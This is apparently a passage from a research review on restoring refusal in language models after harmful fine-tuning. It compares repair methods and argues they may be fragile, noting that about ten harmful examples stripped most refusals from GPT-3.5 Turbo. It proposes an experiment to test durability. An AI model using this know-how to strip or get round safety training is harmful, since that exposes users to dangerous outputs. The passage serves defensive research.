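Good judgment still doesn't show that a model deliberates. SafeReAct trains only activations, and a checklist protects about as well as an argument. Earlier results from RECAP and from Ri and colleagues also suggest that a model can become safer without relying more on its reasoning. To show deliberation, researchers would have to alter a repaired model's reasoning and see whether its decision changed for the right reasons.

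### Repairs and renewed harmful fine-tuning

These studies tested the repairs with harmful requests and, in some cases, jailbreaks. None reports, in its main experiments, the effect of fine-tuning a repaired model on harmful examples again.

A small amount of training can remove or restore refusal, but removing it is easier. Ten harmful examples were enough to remove most refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, while most repairs used about 1,000 examples. A repaired model also has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which an attacker doesn't need the model to do.

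These repairs may be fragile. If a rank-1 update can restore refusal, a similarly small update might remove it. Given what Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues found about fixed refusals, DirectRefusal may be the least durable repair. STAR-1 and ThinkSafe might last somewhat longer because they teach reasons specific to each request.

A direct test would be inexpensive. Researchers could repair copies of one model, each with a different method, then fine-tune every copy on the same 10, 100 and 1,000 harmful examples and measure how quickly each begins to comply with harmful requests.
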